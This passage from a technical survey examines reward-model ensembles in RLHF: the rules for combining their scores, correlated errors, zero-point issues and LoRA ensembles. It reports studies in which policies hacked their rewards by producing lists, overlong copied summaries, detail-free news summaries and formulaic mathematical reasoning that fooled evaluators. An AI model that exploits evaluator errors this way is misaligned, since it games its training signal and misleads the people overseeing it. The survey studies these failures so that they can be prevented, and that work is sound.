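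Their remedy for Type II is to trust labels on rare pairs less. During training, they gradually change each pair's label towards the value at which the policy would stop changing. For pairs that appear rarely, the label reaches that value before the policy has moved far, so the policy stays close to its original preferences. For common pairs, the policy still learns from the labels. In experiments with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, this addition raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of responses to instructions, by about 2 to 4 percentage points in all four settings tested. The remedy works only if the original policy is good where labels are rare.

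The two theoretical papers differ on whether the KL penalty already provides enough caution. Zhu and colleagues regarded it as a practical form of caution because it keeps the policy near text that the training data cover. Rashidinejad and Tian proved that methods with such a penalty can fail even when the policy stays close to its starting point. The disagreement depends largely on where the labelled responses came from. The KL penalty measures distance from the SFT model, which is a reasonable guide to distance from the data only if the SFT model wrote the labelled responses. In Rashidinejad and Tian's examples, the labelled responses are distributed differently from the SFT model's outputs, as happens in practice when developers reuse preference data from other models.

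### Rules for combining the scores

Suppose an ensemble of k reward models gives a response the scores r₁, …, r_k. Their mean is μ = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k and their variance is s² = ((r₁ − μ)² + … + (r_k − μ)²)/k. Researchers have used five main rules to turn the scores into a single reward:

- **Mean:** μ.
- **Median:** the middle score.
- **Minimum:** the lowest score, also called worst-case optimisation.
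- **Mean minus variance:** μ − λs², also called uncertainty-weighted optimisation, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
- **Mean minus standard deviation:** μ − s.

For example, five reward models might each score three responses to the same prompt. Response A scores 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.2. Response B is worse than A, but the first model badly overrates it, so it scores 6.0, 0.8, 1.5, 1.0 and 1.2. Response C is also bad, but all five models overrate it, so it scores 4.1, 3.9, 4.0, 4.2 and 3.8.

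| Rule | A | B | C | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.10 | 4.00 | B |
| Median | 2.00 | 1.20 | 4.00 | A |
| Minimum | 1.80 | 0.80 | 3.80 | A |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.99 | 0.17 | 3.99 | A |
| Mean − standard deviation | 1.86 | 0.14 | 3.86 | A |

Only the mean ranks B above A, because one very high score outweighs four low ones. The variance rule picks A over B for any λ above about 0.03. Once C is available, every rule picks it. No value of λ prevents this, because the models' scores for C vary exactly as much as their scores for A.

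If B in the same example were in fact excellent and only the first model had scored it correctly, the four rules that pick A would all be wrong. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the first model is right or wrong about B.

Taking the mean is not a cautious rule, but it reduces random error. If the five models make independent errors with standard deviation σ, the error of their mean has standard deviation σ/√5, or about 0.45σ. Among 1,000 responses of equal quality, the one with the highest mean score is overrated by about 1.4σ on average, compared with 3.2σ when a single model picks the top response. The benefit is smaller when the errors are correlated.

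With five reward models, the median score tolerates two that overrate a response, but not three. The minimum tolerates four, because it stays at or below the true score as long as one model does not overrate the response, and that can be a different model for each response. However, the minimum also scores a good response too low if any one model underrates it.

The variance rule needs tuning because variance has squared units. Multiplying all the scores by 2 doubles their mean but quadruples their variance, so a λ that suits one set of reward models may be too strong or too weak for another. The standard deviation avoids this problem because it scales in proportion to the scores.

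### Scores with different zero points

Developers need the models' scores to share a zero point before applying these rules. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score gaps, so adding one constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt, and a different constant for another prompt, doesn't change its training loss. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum and the median are meaningless if these constants differ between models.

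Suppose the first model, which overrates B, now scores every response to this prompt 10 points lower than before. It gives A −8.0 and B −4.0, so it still scores B four points higher than A. The other models' scores have not changed.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0 | 0.1 | B |
| Median | 1.9 | 1.0 | A |
| Minimum | −8.0 | −4.0 | B |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −8.0 | −2.0 | B |
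| Mean − standard deviation | −4.0 | −2.0 | B |

The minimum now always comes from the first model, so the ensemble reproduces that model's ranking, including its mistake. The two rules that penalise spread also fail. The first model's scores are now far below the others', and because it overrates B, its score for B is closer to theirs than its score for A is. The models therefore appear to disagree less about B. The median still picks A here, but if all five constants were far apart, it would always follow whichever model was in the middle. Only the mean keeps its earlier ranking of responses to the same prompt, because the constants shift every response's mean equally.

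For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues adjusted the reward model so that the human demonstrations had an average score of zero. This doesn't solve the problem, because it sets a single constant for the whole model, and the constants here can vary from prompt to prompt.

Eisenstein and colleagues solved the problem by adding a small term to the training loss:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², with η = 0.01.

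The new term is smallest when the two scores add up to zero. For a single pair, this sets the zero point halfway between the two scores and leaves the best gap between them unchanged. Reward models trained with this term therefore tend to use similar zero points for the same prompt. Some difference may remain on new prompts, where the models have to generalise this behaviour. Models trained on labels for individual responses, such as whether a summary is factually correct, do not have differing zero points because those labels fix the zero point.

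The theoretical work handles the same ambiguity by measuring rewards against a reference, which is why Zhu and colleagues subtract the vector v from the features. Without this subtraction, their formula can give a response an enormous uncertainty because of a feature that every response shares and that no comparison can measure. They suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. An ensemble could do something similar by subtracting each model's score for one fixed response to the prompt, though this requires scoring an extra response.

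### The first test on language models

Coste and colleagues ran what they called the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation in language models. They used the small-scale gold-model simulation described earlier, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

Coste and colleagues built each ensemble from five reward models of the same size, and repeated the experiment with models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. All five models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data, with 46,000 prompts. They differed only in random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers did not give each model a separate portion of the data, because reward models trained on less data perform worse.

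In the runs with 25% of the labels wrong, all five models learned from the same wrong labels. The ensemble could average out differences in how each model responded to those labels, but not the errors that the labels caused in all five.

For best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules tested for combining the models' scores (the mean, the minimum and the mean minus variance) beat a single reward model. At n = 12,500, the gold score was up to about 30% higher with perfect labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimisation, but the mean showed some when the labels were noisy.

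A percentage gain in gold score is hard to interpret because it depends on the score's zero point, whereas a win rate does not. With noisy labels, the 44-million-parameter ensemble chose a response with a higher gold score than a single model's choice on about 58% of prompts, whichever rule the ensemble used. A gain of about 75% in average score therefore corresponded to a fairly modest win rate.

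Win rates also show the benefits of averaging and caution separately. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the ensemble's response beat a single model's, with noisy labels and λ = 0.5.

| Reward-model size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, mean − variance | PPO, mean | PPO, mean − variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 63.1 |

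Averaging alone provided most of the benefit in best-of-n sampling, but caution mattered more under PPO. With the smallest reward models, a PPO policy trained on the mean did no better than one trained on a single model, while the variance rule gave a clear improvement. PPO can move the policy towards responses that the SFT model would almost never produce, so it has more opportunity to exploit one faulty model in the ensemble. The PPO figures varied by about 3 percentage points across the comparisons with individual reward models, so differences smaller than that between PPO figures mean little.

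Without a KL penalty, PPO still overoptimised against the minimum and the variance rule, though less than against a single reward model. With a penalty of β = 0.01, both rules prevented overoptimisation without a noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model had needed a penalty 20 times as strong to prevent it, which reduced quality. When Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 PPO steps at β = 0.01, the quality of the ensemble-trained policies remained stable.

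Measurements of disagreement between the models support the proposed explanation. With perfect labels, the variance between the five scores nearly tripled during PPO training on the mean. With noisy labels, it started higher and grew about 2.5 times. Under the variance rule with λ = 0.1 and noisy labels, it grew by only about 20%. Training on the mean thus led the policy towards responses on which the models disagreed, and the penalty largely prevented this. However, the penalty directly rewards low variance, so low variance doesn't show that the scores were correct.

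The results did not depend much on the settings. Ensembles of four models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth model usually added little. Most reasonable values of λ worked. The advantage held when the researchers raised the proportion of wrong labels to 35%, changed the amount of training data or used larger reward models.

Choosing the best of the five models in advance would not have been a reliable alternative, because the one with the highest loss on held-out data did not lead to overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did. Held-out loss measures performance on familiar responses, and the five models differed mainly in how they scored unfamiliar ones.

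When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model named the right one but then kept repeating that it was a major hub for several airlines. The policies trained with the minimum and variance rules avoided this repetition, but one placed the airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles away, when the real distance is about 14 miles. Cautious scoring removed the repetition, which the reward models disagreed about, but did not supply facts that were missing from all of them.

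An ensemble of five needs five rounds of fine-tuning and five scores for every response. Coste and colleagues argued that this takes relatively little computation, because all five can start from one pretrained model, whereas a larger reward model requires more pretraining. Scoring still adds computation throughout policy training, and other methods try to estimate uncertainty with less. Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before policy training began, and they left open whether ensembles help as much when developers keep retraining the reward models on new labels.

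### A test with human preference data

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested ensembles on preferences from human raters and reached a less favourable conclusion. One dataset covered summaries of Reddit posts, and the other covered replies from a helpful assistant. They trained reward models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters and combined them in groups of five. The models within each ensemble discussed here differed only in their fine-tuning seed, as in the earlier study. Ensembles of models with different pretraining seeds did better.

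A larger reward model from the T5 family scored the policies' responses. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which it scored the best-of-n response, chosen by the 3-billion-parameter reward models, higher than an SFT response.

| Scoring rule | Summaries, n = 64 | Assistant, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Mean | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Median | 86.7 | 79.0 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 78.8 |
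| Mean − standard deviation | 87.2 | 78.8 |

Every rule beat a single model by a small margin, and the mean did best on both tasks. Most of the benefit also came from averaging in the best-of-n results of Coste and colleagues. Selection was much weaker here, with at most 64 samples instead of 12,500, so one model's extreme errors were less likely to decide the outcome. However, on summaries with the smallest reward models, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation did slightly better than the mean.

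Reinforcement learning exposed larger differences. For each strength of the KL penalty, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence. These are the larger reward model's average scores for the assistant policies trained with 220-million-parameter reward models:

| KL penalty | Single model | Mean | Median | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
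| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.59 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

At a penalty of 0.05, the single-model policy had already declined, while the ensemble policies were close to their best or still improving. At 0.025, all of them were much worse. The ensembles delayed overoptimisation but did not prevent it, and the most cautious of the three rules did only slightly better than the mean. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, by contrast, the ensemble policies reached their highest scores at the weakest penalty tested, 0.01.

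The penalty values can't be compared directly with those in the earlier study because the effect of β depends on the reward scale, but the difference in outcomes is still informative. In the simulation, the wrong labels were random, and a cautious ensemble with a small penalty avoided overoptimisation. Human raters also have consistent preferences for features such as length, which can produce errors that all five models share.

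The results may even overstate the benefit of ensembles. The larger reward model used to evaluate the policies was trained on the same preference data as the reward models being tested, so it could share some of their faults. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation for the largest reward models with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on that data. Ensembles still did better than single models, but the PaLM 2 evaluation showed more cases in which quality fell as the policy moved further from the SFT model.

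## Errors that all members of an ensemble share

Averaging the scores of five reward models removes most of their random error only if the errors are independent. Reward models that start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same preference pairs make many of the same mistakes, which averaging does not remove.

### How correlation limits the benefit

Suppose that each of k reward models has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, between 0 and 1. Each error then splits into a part common to all the models, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to one model, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging leaves the common part unchanged and divides the variance of the specific parts by k. The error of the mean therefore has variance

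σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation, five models | Lowest possible, any number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45σ | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.60σ | 0.45σ |
| 0.5 | 0.77σ | 0.71σ |
| 0.8 | 0.92σ | 0.89σ |

Adding models to an ensemble helps little when their errors are strongly correlated. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives the effective number of independent models as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.8, five models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and even a very large ensemble is equivalent to no more than 1/ρ, or 1.25.

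Correlation weakens the protection against selection by the same factor. In the earlier example of choosing among 1,000 equally good responses, averaging five independent models cut the overrating from 3.2σ to 1.4σ. With ρ = 0.8 and normally distributed errors, averaging cuts the overrating only to 3.0σ.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows that the same limit applies to accuracy when models are combined. As the number of models grows, accuracy approaches 100% if their errors are independent, but levels off if their errors are correlated. If each model ranks a pair correctly 70% of the time, five models with independent errors would reach about 88%. With ρ = 0.8, accuracy would not exceed about 72%, however many models were combined.

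*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers a proof that averaging reward models from different training runs mitigates reward hacking. However, an average over many runs of one training procedure approaches that procedure's typical result, which matches the true reward only if the procedure is right on average.

Penalising disagreement does not overcome the limit. The expected variance of the k scores around their mean is σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k. For five models with independent errors, the typical spread is 0.89σ and the error of the mean is 0.45σ. With ρ = 0.8, the spread falls to 0.40σ and the error rises to 0.92σ. The models therefore disagree less as their errors become more correlated, even though averaging removes less of the error.

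Afrin and Shihab also proved that no one can detect a shared error from the scores alone. Suppose five models all give a response a score of 4. Its true quality could be 4, or it could be 1 with every model scoring it 3 points too high. The scores are identical in both cases, so no rule for combining them can distinguish the two. That requires outside evidence, such as a new human label or a checked answer.

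Researchers who use a stronger model's scores as that outside evidence can also overestimate the shared error. They estimate each reward model's error by subtracting the stronger model's score from the reward model's score, so any random mistake in the stronger model's score appears in all the estimates. Afrin and Shihab showed that such a mistake looks exactly like an error the ensemble's members share.

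### A negative result for fine-tuned ensembles

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between reward models predicts their errors. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained language model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Each copy had its own randomly initialised final layer and was trained on its own random half of the comparisons, with each comparison given double weight. Their main model had 417 million parameters, and they ran some tests on models with 117 million and 1.3 billion.

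The first experiment used ensemble disagreement to choose which comparisons to label. Each step selected one of 16 random comparisons, until 4,096 had been labelled. Picking the comparison on which the ensemble disagreed most gave no significant improvement over picking at random. Two other selection methods did no better.

The cause could have been poor uncertainty estimates or a poor way of using them, so Gleave and Irving measured the estimates directly. They trained one reward model on the full dataset, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from them. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was about 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even the best ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

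These results come from one task and small models. They also come from existing summaries, whereas a policy in training moves towards responses on which the members may disagree far more. But the ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated, so the weakness was specific to the disagreement between members.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning keeps each model close to its starting point, which is why it needs few labels and also why the members stay close to one another. Gleave and Irving suggested training several language models instead.

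### Different pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues tested that suggestion in the study published in 2023 and revised in 2024. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes. The five differed only in random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

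On familiar data, the 25 models had similar accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter models, for example, predicted human choices between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The standard deviation was at most 1.2 points across all tasks and model sizes.

Differences between reward models appeared once one of them was used to select responses. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points higher than a random summary. The gap was 1.96 points when scored by reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, and 1.68 points when scored by models from other pretraining runs. This last, smaller gap suggests that models with shared pretraining overrate many of the same responses.

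Disagreement between reward models also grew during reinforcement learning, especially under a weak KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues measured it every 2,000 training steps by sampling five summaries for each prompt and comparing how pairs of reward models ranked them. Pairs from different pretraining runs agreed less than pairs from the same run.

The greater diversity improved the ensembles. The table shows the percentage of the time that a larger T5 reward model preferred the best of 64 summaries to an SFT summary. The ensembles used the mean of their members' scores.

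| Reward models | 220 million | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 70.0 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 72.1 | 85.0 | 90.0 |

At every size, varying the pretraining seed more than doubled the gain over a single model. The difference was smaller on the assistant task, where the 3-billion-parameter ensembles reached 80.5% with different fine-tuning seeds and 81.6% with different pretraining seeds. When PaLM 2 judged the assistant's best-of-32 responses instead, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly.

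In reinforcement learning, ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds postponed the decline in quality. With the smallest reward models and a KL penalty of 0.025, the larger reward model gave an average score of 0.04 to the assistant trained on the mean reward from five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and 1.22 when the five models had different pretraining seeds. The pretraining ensemble's score had also declined, from 1.75 at a penalty of 0.05. Eisenstein and colleagues saw no such decline for pretraining ensembles made up of larger reward models.

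This improvement takes a lot of compute, because each member needs its own pretraining run instead of a short round of fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models so that others could build such ensembles without repeating the pretraining.

### Reward hacks that survived

Policies could score well under the larger reward model and still exploit errors in the ensemble they were trained on. Eisenstein and colleagues examined the outputs of policies trained on the mean of five 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining seeds. They found five patterns in the outputs that ensembling had not prevented. These appeared across the summary task, the assistant task and a third task, writing factually consistent news summaries.

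After training, roughly 50% of the assistant's responses were lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. The proportion rose about as far for policies trained on three of the five individual reward models.

The Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. Human raters had slightly favoured summaries that were longer and copied more. Training amplified these preferences, producing summaries far longer than either the preferred or the rejected ones in the data.

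By contrast, the news summaries became shorter and lost most of their specific detail, which Eisenstein and colleagues measured by the proportion of numbers in the text. A short summary without numbers makes fewer claims that could be wrong. The reward models may have scored factual consistency correctly, but their labels did not cover whether a summary was informative. Ensembles improved results on this task only slightly, and varying the pretraining seed made little difference.

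The labels do not explain the reward for lists as simply, because lists were about as common among rejected responses as among preferred ones. The reward models may have learned to favour some other feature that lists also have, but the experiment did not identify one. Whatever the feature was, most of the models rewarded it despite their separate pretraining runs.

This analysis used only the mean score. A cautious rule might have done better on lists if one or two members had scored them low, but it could not have helped with a habit that every member rewarded.

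### Why the spread can be small far from the data

A cautious rule works only if the reward models disagree about unfamiliar responses. Eisenstein and colleagues cited earlier research showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where two options are about equally likely, but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into a region where every reward model is wrong in the same direction.

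Ensemble members can share errors because the training data determine the trend that each model learns, and the models then extend that trend to new responses. Suppose five reward models give a response 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each unit of some feature. At one unit, the mean score is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.14. At ten units, both are ten times larger, at 10 and 1.4, so the disagreement grows only in proportion to the score.

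Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean leaves a gain of 0.86 points per unit, and taking the minimum leaves 0.8, so the policy still gains by adding more of the feature under either rule. If half the variance is subtracted instead, the score starts to fall only beyond 50 units. If true quality peaks at two units, all three rules push the policy far past the best response.

### Why Coste and colleagues found a better result

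In the simulation by Coste and colleagues, cautious ensembles eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling and, with a small KL penalty, under PPO. The two studies differed in several ways that could explain their different results.

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Gold reward model, with 25% of labels flipped at random in the noisy runs | Human raters |
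| Evaluator | The same gold model, before the flips | Larger reward model trained on the same human labels, PaLM 2, and inspection of outputs |
| Largest best-of-n | 12,500 (8.4 nats) | 64 (3.2 nats) |
| Main reinforcement-learning runs | 3,000 steps, measured along the way | 20,000 steps, separately for each KL penalty |

Ensemble diversity does not explain the difference, because Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed and still got the better result. The number of responses used in best-of-n sampling does not explain it either, because they selected from far more, which should have produced more overoptimisation.

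The labels are a more likely explanation, since averaging can remove some of the error from randomly flipped labels but not the effect of a consistent human preference for longer summaries. Coste and colleagues also collected labels on the SFT model's own responses. Eisenstein and colleagues used assistant labels on responses from a separate 52-billion-parameter model, so some distribution shift existed before policy training began.

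Measured improvement also depends on the evaluator. If the gold model in the simulation gave lists higher scores, a policy that learned to produce them would count as improved. The larger T5 model similarly missed some reward hacking that PaLM 2 detected. Eisenstein and colleagues found the five surviving habits by reading the outputs.

Training to convergence gives a policy more time to find errors. Eisenstein and colleagues noted that a policy measured partway through a run may not have the highest reward possible at its KL divergence, so a single training curve can understate how much exploitation is possible. But step counts are not directly comparable between the two set-ups, and neither study varied these conditions one at a time. The source of the labels is the best-supported explanation because it also fits the kinds of error that survived.

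### Using different base models

Building an ensemble from different developers' models can make it more diverse, because the models differ in data and architecture as well as random seed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent such models are. It tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, on whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct.

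The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula above, nine such models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On a set of preference pairs, the nine models were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones.

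Some questions are harder than others, which makes errors coincide. Kohli controlled for difficulty by grouping the questions according to how much the annotators disagreed, but 66% to 87% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters remained unexplained.

Using different base models still helps. If nine equally good reward models have errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.39, averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation of the error from σ to 0.68σ. Real models differ in quality, however. In Kohli's main test, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 percentage points. Kohli tested prompted language models that voted, so the figures may not carry over exactly to trained reward models with averaged scores.

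In a small test by Afrin and Shihab, a language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five evaluators from three model families gave the answers numerical scores. The answer with the highest mean score was correct 10% of the time, while a perfect evaluator would have found a correct answer about 37% of the time. Taking the minimum score instead gave 10.8%, as did penalising disagreement, which is no clear improvement. The ensemble chose correct answers somewhat more often than its members did on average, and it overrated its choices less. The language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test can't establish small differences between these ways of combining scores.

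Reinforcement learning puts more optimisation pressure on the evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics without using the correct answers. The reward was an evaluator's log-probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With a single evaluator, accuracy rose sharply, then collapsed during extended training while the reward kept rising.

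Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but the same late collapse followed. The policy had found formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong. All four were fairly small general-purpose models, so stronger evaluators might last longer, and the experiment did not test a cautious rule for combining the rewards. Still, it shows that a policy can find errors common to models from different developers without being able to inspect them.

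### Using different data for each member

Another approach is to train each reward model on a different part of the preference data. This makes the members differ where the labels are noisy or scarce, but it can't remove an error that every part of the data produces. In the earlier response-length example, suppose each of five models is trained on its own 2,000 labels for responses of 40 to 80 tokens. At 160 tokens, their scores would typically differ by about 2 points, but all five would be about 99 points too high.

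Training ensemble members on different data has had modest effects in the available experiments. Gleave and Irving found that ensembles whose members saw different random halves of the data had slightly better uncertainty estimates than those whose members saw all of it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Splitting the data also leaves each member with fewer labels to learn from, so Coste and colleagues avoided it.

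More recent systems do use separate data. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a ranking system that sends successive training batches to different reward models and penalises their disagreement. Its developers acknowledge that this does not correct bias shared by all members. They compared the whole ensemble with a single reward model, so their results do not isolate the effect of splitting the data or of the penalty.

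*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports experiments in which several copies of one language model generated the rewards for their own training on mathematics. Separate data and separate updates quickly made the copies' answers more diverse. With the total number of sampled answers fixed, four copies were only marginally more accurate than two, and eight were no better than four or slightly worse. Diversity kept rising over that range, so it did not by itself improve results.

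### Rewarding diversity during training

Developers can also push the members apart by adding a penalty to the training loss. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) tested this with models that predict text, and measured spread as the difference between the average loss of the members and the loss of their combined prediction. The penalty increased the spread at every model size but also made the individual members worse. The two effects largely cancelled out, so the ensemble's predictions improved little.

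The same study measured how much diversity the members lose by sharing the early part of their training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small character-level models together up to some point, then continued each one separately with the data in a different order. If b/T is the shared fraction of training, the fraction of spread lost was approximately

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445.

Runs that shared half their training had about 63% less spread than fully independent runs would have had. Extrapolating the formula to 90% shared training gives a reduction of about 82%. LoRA adapters, which change only a small part of the network, had between a quarter and half the spread of full training from the same late checkpoint.

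Reward models usually share all of their pretraining and differ only in a brief final stage, so these results support Gleave and Irving's explanation. However, the results come from models that continued to predict text, whereas a reward model learns a new task during fine-tuning. The formula therefore should not be used to calculate the spread of a reward-model ensemble.

Larger models may reduce the shared error. In the families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied, it fell faster with model size than the spread between members did. For one family of open models, a tenfold increase in size would reduce the shared error by about 42% and the spread by about 31%. The spread would then make up a growing share of the total error, although the size of this trend depends on an uncertain estimate of the lowest achievable loss. These results also come from ordinary text prediction, where no policy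 is optimised against the model. In the best-of-n tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, the gap between reward models with the same pretraining and those with different pretraining did not disappear as the models grew.

In Rentschler and Roberts' mathematics experiment, showing a single evaluator some of the correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. Accuracy remained stable when they gave the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the training problems. With answers to only 1%, accuracy fell slightly during extended training but did not collapse.

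## Estimating uncertainty without a full ensemble

A full ensemble requires training, storing and running k reward models, and under PPO all of them must stay in memory alongside the policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, did not have enough memory to run PPO with three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models. A developer with limited memory must also choose between several small reward models and one larger, more robust one.

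Some methods use less compute than a full ensemble by estimating uncertainty from a single network, sometimes with small additions. Weight averaging also takes little compute to run, but it produces a score without an uncertainty estimate.

### Noisy labels and missing data

A reward can be uncertain because labellers disagree (aleatoric uncertainty) or because there are too few relevant labels (epistemic uncertainty).

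Collecting more labels reduces uncertainty about the preference rate but does not reduce disagreement among labellers. Suppose 100 labellers compare two responses and 73 prefer the first. The estimated preference rate has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. With 10,000 labellers, the standard error falls to about 0.44 points, but roughly 27% of them will still prefer the second response.

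Distribution shift mainly creates uncertainty from missing data, because the policy moves to responses that few labels cover. A penalty for label noise addresses a different problem and can lower the scores of good responses. If thousands of labellers split evenly between two excellent responses, the labels show that the two are about equally good, and there is no reason to lower either score.

### Ensembles that share most of their parameters

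The reward models in an ensemble can share one large network, called the backbone, and differ only in small added parts. Let M be the number of parameters in the backbone, L the number in the final scoring layer and A the number in an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

| Ensemble of k members | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Separate models | k(M + L) |
| Shared backbone, separate scoring layers | M + kL |
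| Shared backbone, separate adapters and scoring layers | M + kL + kA |

If the ensemble members share a backbone and differ only in their scoring layers, one pass through the backbone gives all k scores. However, every member scores the response from the same features. If the backbone gives a right answer and a wrong one the same features, each member will score the two equally, so the members will not disagree about which is better.

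Adapters also allow the features to differ between ensemble members. They usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a d × d weight matrix W and adds a product BA to it, where B is d × r, A is r × d, and r is much smaller than d. For d = 4,096 and r = 32, the adapter has about 262,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million parameters in W. LoRA saves memory, but each member still needs its own pass through the network for every response.

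Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared these designs using 7-billion-parameter Llama models and ensembles of three. They found that training only the adapters worked poorly because the backbone had never learned to predict rewards, so they first trained the whole backbone on one preference dataset, then the adapters on another. The ensemble members therefore shared part of their reward training as well as all of their pretraining.

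GPT-4 compared the resulting responses with those of a GPT-3 baseline. Every type of ensemble had a higher win rate than a single reward model. In best-of-n sampling, with n between 50 and 200, the LoRA ensemble did about as well as three separate models. It did best under PPO, though that comparison did not include separate models. On MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations, the LoRA policy scored 4.35 and the policy trained with separate scoring layers scored 4.20, each plus or minus about 0.1. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation worked no better than taking the mean, so the experiment is stronger evidence for efficient averaging than for efficient uncertainty estimation.

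### Making the adapters differ

LoRA ensemble members can be even more alike than fully fine-tuned ones. Each adapter's B matrix starts at zero, so the adapter initially leaves the backbone unchanged, and training then changes the backbone only a little. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary LoRA ensembles gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, and added a term to the training objective to make the adapters differ more.

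The term works on the A matrices, which determine what each adapter reads from the network's internal state. Zhai and colleagues stack the matrices of all k members into one tall matrix and reward a high value of

(sum of its singular values) / (square root of the sum of their squares).

The numerator, the nuclear norm, is a substitute for the number of independent rows, which is hard to optimise directly. The denominator prevents training from raising the ratio by making the weights larger. For five adapters with r = 32 and equal singular values, the ratio is √32 ≈ 5.7 if all five are identical and √160 ≈ 12.6 if all their rows are perpendicular.

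But different weights do not guarantee different scores. Zhai and colleagues also train the members' average score, rather than each member's own score, to fit the preference labels. If one member's scores rise and another's fall by the same amount, the average stays the same and so does the fit. The spread of the members' scores therefore does not strictly measure how much reward models that fit the data can differ.

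The main experiment used Reddit summaries and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy against an ensemble of five reward models, built on a 350-million-parameter model. A 6-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. A second experiment used 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and human labels for assistant replies. Reward-model accuracy on these replies rose from 68.5% with full fine-tuning of one model to 71.0% with a LoRA ensemble and 72.0% with the diversity term. On summaries, the accuracies of the three methods differed by at most 0.3 points.

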